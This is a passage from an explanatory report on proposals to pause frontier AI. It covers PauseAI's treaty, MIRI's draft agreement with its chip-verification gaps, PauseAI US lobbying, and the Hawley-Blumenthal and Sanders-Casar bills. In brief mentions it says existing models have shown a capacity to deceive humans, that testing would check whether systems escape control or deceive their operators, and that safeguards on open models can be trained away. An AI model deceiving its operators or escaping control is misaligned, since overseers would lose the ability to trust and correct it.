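| Tamper-proof modules that count operations | Several years | Nobody has built them for this purpose, and a run split into parts may evade them |

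The second control had lost some of its value by the time the paper appeared. Researchers at Google DeepMind had shown that they could train models across sites with about a hundredth of the connection speed developers previously needed. A pause that began soon would therefore rely on inspectors, sales records, export controls and firmware that a determined government could probably defeat.

Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, has since identified a larger gap, the lack of measures for finding hidden chips. He and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and listed eight kinds of such measures, from satellites to interviews with informants. They credit the Pause Button paper with none of them, although it mentions satellites and energy monitoring in passing. PauseAI Global's much shorter list is better in this respect because it includes whistleblowers.

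Al Ramiah and colleagues also want challenge inspections, which let one country demand a surprise visit to another's site. They borrow the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention. No member asked for such an inspection in the convention's first twenty-five years, even though several accused others of cheating. An AI agency would need governments willing to use its powers.

### What a fuller agreement contains

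MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 specifies many details that the PauseAI proposal leaves open. Besides setting stricter limits on large training runs, it would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a third of their top speed, they would need six years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the upper limit above which MIRI would ban training, so a small unmonitored cluster could not break that ban in any useful time. It could, however, pass the lower limit of 10²² FLOP, above which a run would need approval, in about three weeks.

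| | PauseAI Global, February 2025 | MIRI, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Essential members | United States and China | United States and China |
| Decisions | No single-country veto over the treaty; no voting rules for the agency | Unanimous council, at first only the United States and China |
| Unmonitored chips | No limit | Up to 16 H100-equivalents together |
| Non-members | No rules | Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and sanctions |
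| Violations | No penalties | Diplomacy and sanctions, then action to disrupt the project |

MIRI and PauseAI Global differ most on vetoes. PauseAI Global wants to stop any country from blocking the treaty, whereas MIRI would give the United States and China a veto over the council's decisions. MIRI's choice is more realistic, since neither country is likely to let others outvote it on its own security. But the council also approves challenge inspections, and if the veto applies to those approvals, either country could block inspections of its own sites. MIRI partly addresses this by having each country use its own intelligence services to check on the other.

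MIRI would also ban some AI research, to stop progress through better algorithms. Inspectors would interview the people able to do this research, who MIRI estimates number in the thousands or tens of thousands. If a country kept working towards superintelligence despite sanctions, treaty members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" it. MIRI does not specify these means, but the wording could cover sabotage or military force. A government would need to know whether it was agreeing to such measures, and this is not specified in the PauseAI proposal.

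MIRI acknowledges that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI, that inspections might expose secrets, and that governments could abuse the monitoring. It suggests starting with transparency measures and building up to the full agreement in stages. When the draft appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, MIRI still said that the political will for the agreement did not exist.

### Secret projects and the race with China

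A government might still cheat on such an agreement. Barnett warns that countries could stockpile chips before a treaty took effect or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. An honest country would also find it hard to prove that it had no secret programme. But few researchers can advance the frontier, and rivals might notice if several of the best disappeared from public view.

A more sweeping objection is that nobody can stop AI. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (2026) argues that no single regulator controls the money and expertise behind the race, so governments should restrict the most dangerous uses instead. Its example is a June 2026 order from the US Commerce Department requiring Anthropic to take its strongest models out of service. Anthropic responded that the weakness behind the order could also be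 reproduced in rival systems. This is good evidence against relying on orders to one company, but controlling uses would be harder than controlling training, because inspectors would have to find much smaller clusters of chips. Barnett explains that developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model and only a few to run it.

The more common worry is that the United States would pause without China. MIRI estimated in late 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up.

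Elmore told the Future of Life Institute podcast in 2024 that the United States should pause whether or not China does. She argued that a neighbour building a bomb that might go off is no reason to build one yourself, and that if America paused and China destroyed the world a year later, people would at least have had that year. She also doubted that China wanted advanced AI as much as Americans assumed, since its government worries about what chatbots might say about the Communist Party. That argument is weaker now that Chinese companies have trained models close to the frontier. Her stronger argument was that America cannot expect China to consider a pause that America will not consider itself.

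Her bomb analogy works only if the system is about equally dangerous no matter who builds it. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the nationality of its developer hardly matters, and a delay is worth having. If an American company could control one and a Chinese company could not, or if both could but would use it very differently, six months might decide the outcome. The podcast's host raised a version of this argument with Elmore, and she replied that such justifications had created the race. That may be true, but the justification could still be right.

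PauseAI Global appears to give two answers on whether a country should pause alone. In both October 2024 and February 2025, it wrote that "individual countries can and should implement this measure right now", especially the United States. In the next paragraph, it argued that the pause must be global because nobody can expect countries to give up their competitive advantage for long unless others do the same. Da Rui and Fournes call a unilateral pause "no long-term answer".

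In an online discussion, a commenter asked Elmore whether the first sentence amounted to support for a unilateral pause. She replied that it expressed a moral duty for everyone to stop advancing dangerous capabilities whatever others do, though ideally everyone would pause together. Speaking for herself and not for PauseAI US, she said a unilateral pause would be safer than none. She argued that an American pause would slow other countries too, because they could no longer copy American research.

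This removes the logical contradiction, since a country can have a duty that nobody expects it to fulfil. It also commits Elmore to a more demanding position than the treaty's. The United States would stop under the treaty in return for verified promises from China, but Elmore's view implies that it should stop even without them, though this might gain only a few months.

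## What PauseAI US asks of American lawmakers

The US president negotiates treaties, and two-thirds of the senators voting must approve them. The House of Representatives has a say only over any money or domestic laws a treaty needs. A treaty is therefore an odd request to make of most members of Congress, and PauseAI US has added smaller requests as its lobbying has grown.

### Information kits and first meetings

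PauseAI US's *Gov't Action Kit*, a plan dated 3 September 2024, describes a kit for every member of Congress, every governor, the president, the vice president and the cabinet, about 600 people in all. Another 200 kits would go to news organisations. Each politician would get a signed letter from a volunteer in their constituency, two paperbacks by the project's leader, Louis Berman, a T-shirt, a cap and a booklet of legislative ideas. The planners budgeted $50,000, or about $62 a kit.

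They ruled out including draft legislation in the kit, so a politician persuaded by it would have had no bill to introduce. They called the kit educational and wanted to avoid lobbying, which American tax law limits for charities such as PauseAI US.

For concrete steps, the plan referred readers to PauseAI Global's website. It also said that no government had yet passed a law or taken executive action in line with "our proposal", with a link to the PauseAI proposal. So in 2024 PauseAI US was willing to present the longer text as its own, though "our" may have meant both organisations, since Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI Global was helping to oversee the project.

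Felix De Simone, the organising director of PauseAI US, had been lobbying in Washington since August 2024. He had already met 16 congressional offices from both parties, focusing on the committees that deal with technology, and planned to meet more than 50 others within six months. De Simone said that groups such as the Center for AI Safety worked mostly on domestic rules, while PauseAI US would persuade Congress that countries could coordinate. He told staff to think of advanced AI as a "doomsday device" that could end the world no matter who built it, rather than as a weapon for the country that built it first.

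Many lawmakers' offices had never heard that people might lose control of AI, and De Simone found some of them open even to a pause. He presented the pause as "pro-safe innovation" and compared it with the regulation of aviation and nuclear power. The comparison supports licensing better than a halt, because regulators approve new aircraft against known standards while airlines keep flying.

### State laws and the vote on preemption

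In a later appeal for local organisers, PauseAI US asked for federal and state safeguards on frontier AI as well as a treaty, but it did not list the safeguards.

In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred state and local governments from regulating AI for ten years, a step known as preemption. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1, according to Action Network's *Stop Congress from deregulating AI*, a letter from another campaign. PauseAI US called the result a "grassroots victory" in its August 2025 newsletter.

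PauseAI US counts 500 calls from its supporters against preemption, an average of five per senator, and says others probably went unreported. Many organisations opposed the ban, and the lopsided vote suggests the ban would have failed even without PauseAI US. The vote only preserved the states' power to make rules, and supporters of preemption later tried again through the military budget.

### The requests at PauseCon 2026

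The most detailed set of requests comes from PauseCon, a conference on grassroots lobbying that PauseAI US scheduled for 11 to 14 April 2026 in Washington. De Simone arranged congressional meetings for at least sixty people, by the account of one sympathetic participant, who also described what they asked for:

- support for a global treaty to halt frontier AI development
- a public statement about the risk of human extinction from AI
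- as a compromise, support for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal

Volunteers were supposed to lead with the first two requests. A public statement is the easiest request to grant, since a lawmaker only has to give a speech. It also suits PauseAI US, which expects to do most of its good by changing what politicians take seriously.

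Volunteers made extra requests of members of some committees. They asked members of committees that deal with foreign affairs or China to hold a hearing on extinction risk and a possible treaty, and members of the commerce committees to hold one on extinction risk and domestic regulation. They also asked senators on the Commerce Committee to push for a floor vote on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Republicans controlled the committees, so these requests were of little use to a volunteer from New Jersey whose representatives were all Democrats.

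PauseAI US gave the volunteers four arguments for a treaty. China has said publicly that it also does not want to lose control of AI, and bitter rivals cooperated during the Cold War. Inspectors could verify a halt because so few companies make advanced chips, and polls and public statements show wide support for a ban. The argument about China is the weakest, because a government can fear losing control and still believe that its own engineers will keep it. The Cold War precedent is also mixed, because the United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when each already had more than a thousand. PauseAI US wants countries to stop before anyone has the dangerous system.

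Connor Leahy, an AI entrepreneur who campaigns against superintelligence, advised the volunteers to say "multilateral agreement" rather than "treaty", because a treaty needs Senate approval. He also recalled telling a hostile staffer that a unilateral pause would obviously be dumb. But Elmore thinks a unilateral pause would be safer than none, so a staffer who asked about China could have heard either answer.

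The public demand also differed from the one made in the meetings. PauseAI DC's *PauseAI Capitol Day of Action*, the invitation to a demonstration on 13 April, called for regulations "to ban unsafe superhuman AI". This is narrower than a halt to frontier development, which would stop the next large model whether or not it was superhuman. Under the ban, companies could keep training larger models until one came close to that level, and somebody would have to recognise when it did.

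### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the Senate in September 2025. It covers AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the compute limit in PauseAI Global's proposal. The energy secretary could propose another definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by law.

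The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a programme to test whether AI systems might escape control, deceive their operators, help an adversary build weapons or threaten critical infrastructure. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department requested, including code, training data and the model's parameters. A developer that refused could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

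Suppose a company wants to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A pause on frontier training would stop it from starting. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, events would go like this:

1. The company starts the run without asking for permission.
2. It finishes the model and uses it internally, perhaps to help design the next one. The bill restricts only deployment, which it defines as giving access to people outside the company.
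3. Before releasing the model, the company joins the programme and supplies the information that the department has requested.
4. The department tests the model and sends the company a report on its risks.
5. The company may release the model even if the report is alarming, because the bill makes release depend on cooperation and not on the result.

MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomes the bill as a first step but criticizes it for not requiring developers to disclose anything before training or internal use. It adds that the bill has no international provisions and would not by itself prevent superintelligence. However, the bill counts anyone who takes steps to start a covered training run as a developer, so the department could perhaps demand information early, though it could not stop the run.

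The bill might lead to a pause indirectly. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including licensing requirements and ways to monitor AI hardware. It would update the plan every year until the programme ended after seven years. If superintelligence seemed likely, officials would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization". Nationalization could work against PauseAI US's aims, because a government that owned the leading AI project might pursue the race with China that De Simone warns about.

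Some people at PauseCon considered the Act a messaging bill, which sponsors introduce mainly to make a point, while others saw it as solid transparency regulation. In July 2026, Modern Action's constituent guide, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, still listed the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee as its latest action, which supports the first view. The bill also provides no new money for the testing.

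The Act's provisions are serious, but its chances of passing are weak. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) describes it as a "de facto regulatory scheme" because of the compulsory disclosure and the fines, and expects active regulation to follow if it passes. The idea may also survive in another bill, since a much longer draft from the office of Sen. Blackburn, a Republican, has a part with the same section headings on participation, penalties and an evaluation programme. As a compromise with opponents of a pause, however, the Act gives up the pause entirely, since every training run could go ahead.

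### Liability and copyright

PauseAI Global's proposal contains two further measures that Congress could pass without a treaty. One would make the creators of an AI model liable for crimes that people commit with it. The other would ban training on copyrighted material.

The liability rule would be a large change, because American law does not usually hold a manufacturer responsible for a customer's crime. In 2005 Congress protected gunmakers from most lawsuits of this kind. A developer who had to pay for fraud or hacking committed with its model would have a strong reason to test the model before release. But the proposal leaves open whether a developer would have to be at fault to be liable. If careful developers also had to pay, as companies that use explosives do when a blast damages a neighbour's house, the rule would work like a tax on risky models. If only careless developers had to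 pay, courts would have to decide what reasonable care means for a technology that nobody fully understands.

Causation is just as unclear. A swindler who uses a chatbot to correct the spelling in a letter has committed a crime with an AI system, but he could have done it without one. Open models are also a problem, because anyone can download the parameters and train the safeguards away. If the original developer remained liable, few companies would risk publishing a model. If liability passed to whoever modified it last, victims would often have to sue someone who could not pay. The rule would help least against human extinction, the danger PauseAI US cares about most, because nobody could sue afterward.

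A copyright ban would affect almost every language model. In the United States, authors own the copyright in a text as soon as they write it down, so most forum posts and product reviews are copyrighted. In June 2025 a federal judge held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on lawfully purchased books was fair use, and the ban would override that. Read literally, the ban would cover even licensed works. It would also apply to a small model for reading X-rays if the images came from copyrighted journals, but it would not limit the size of a model trained only on a company's own material and public-domain works.

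Elmore would not promote a rule like this, because it would hide her real reason for wanting a pause. She also told the Future of Life Institute podcast that companies had begun to train on synthetic, or AI-generated, data, although that too derived from web text. Campaigners who relied on copyright would have little left to argue once companies found enough legal data.

PauseAI US did not include either measure in the requests it gave volunteers for PauseCon, and it does not mention them in its appeals to donors. Its 2024 reference to "our proposal" is too general to count as lobbying for them. PauseAI Global's later break with the group does not settle whether PauseAI US lobbied for them, because in its announcement, *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, PauseAI Global objected to attacks on people's character, not to the group's position on liability or copyright.

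### The Sanders-Casar bill

In September 2026, Congress received a proposal much closer to a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed banning superintelligence permanently and pausing advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

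| | Treaty sought by PauseAI US | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Sanders-Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| New frontier training | Stops worldwide | Continues | Stops in the United States |
| When the restriction ends | When developers can build the systems safely | No restriction on training | When the department has issued its rules |
| Superintelligence | No development until it is safe | Officials propose options to Congress | Permanent ban |
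| Other countries | Covered by the treaty | No provision | The United States seeks agreements |

The bill's pause could be much shorter than the one Elmore wants, because a department could write its rules within a year or two, even if researchers still had no way to show that the next model was safe. The bill's ban on superintelligence is stricter than her position, because she would accept such a system if people could be confident of its safety. The bill would also take effect in the United States without waiting for China. Elmore personally supports that, but the volunteers at PauseCon were not asking for it.

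The definition of superintelligence may cause the most trouble. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the Sanders-Casar bill, includes any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Hawley and Blumenthal require "most domains or tasks", as well as long periods of autonomous work and a potential ability to modify itself in ways that escape human control. Current models already outperform most people at mathematics, programming and many exams, so a court might find that they meet the Sanders-Casar test. The Sanders-Casar bill also bans systems with certain "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to deceive humans, which researchers have observed in existing models. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs, but its wording might restrict more than he suggested.

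Opponents focused on what a ban would sacrifice. ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), a statement from a technology think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" because better systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Losing those benefits is a real drawback of any long pause, including PauseAI US's, but the statement does not help readers weigh it against a risk of extinction. The Alliance for Secure AI, which favours an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". President Trump told the UN General Assembly that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. His opposition is at least as serious for PauseAI US, because Congress can override his veto of a bill but cannot negotiate a treaty for him.

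Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also wants federal rules for frontier developers but opposes a general pause. Under his approach, companies could continue many of the training runs that PauseAI US wants to stop.

It is unclear whether PauseAI US supports the Sanders-Casar bill. The bill overlaps with the group's platform, but Roll Call quoted nobody from PauseAI US in its report on the reactions. The group might have reasons not to endorse the bill, since it lobbies both parties and the two sponsors are leading progressives. The only bill among its latest detailed requests, from PauseCon, is Hawley and Blumenthal's.

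PauseAI US says it has held 194 meetings with lawmakers and prompted more than 5,000 calls and emails. Congress has not passed a law that would pause a training run. Both bills will lapse when the current term ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.
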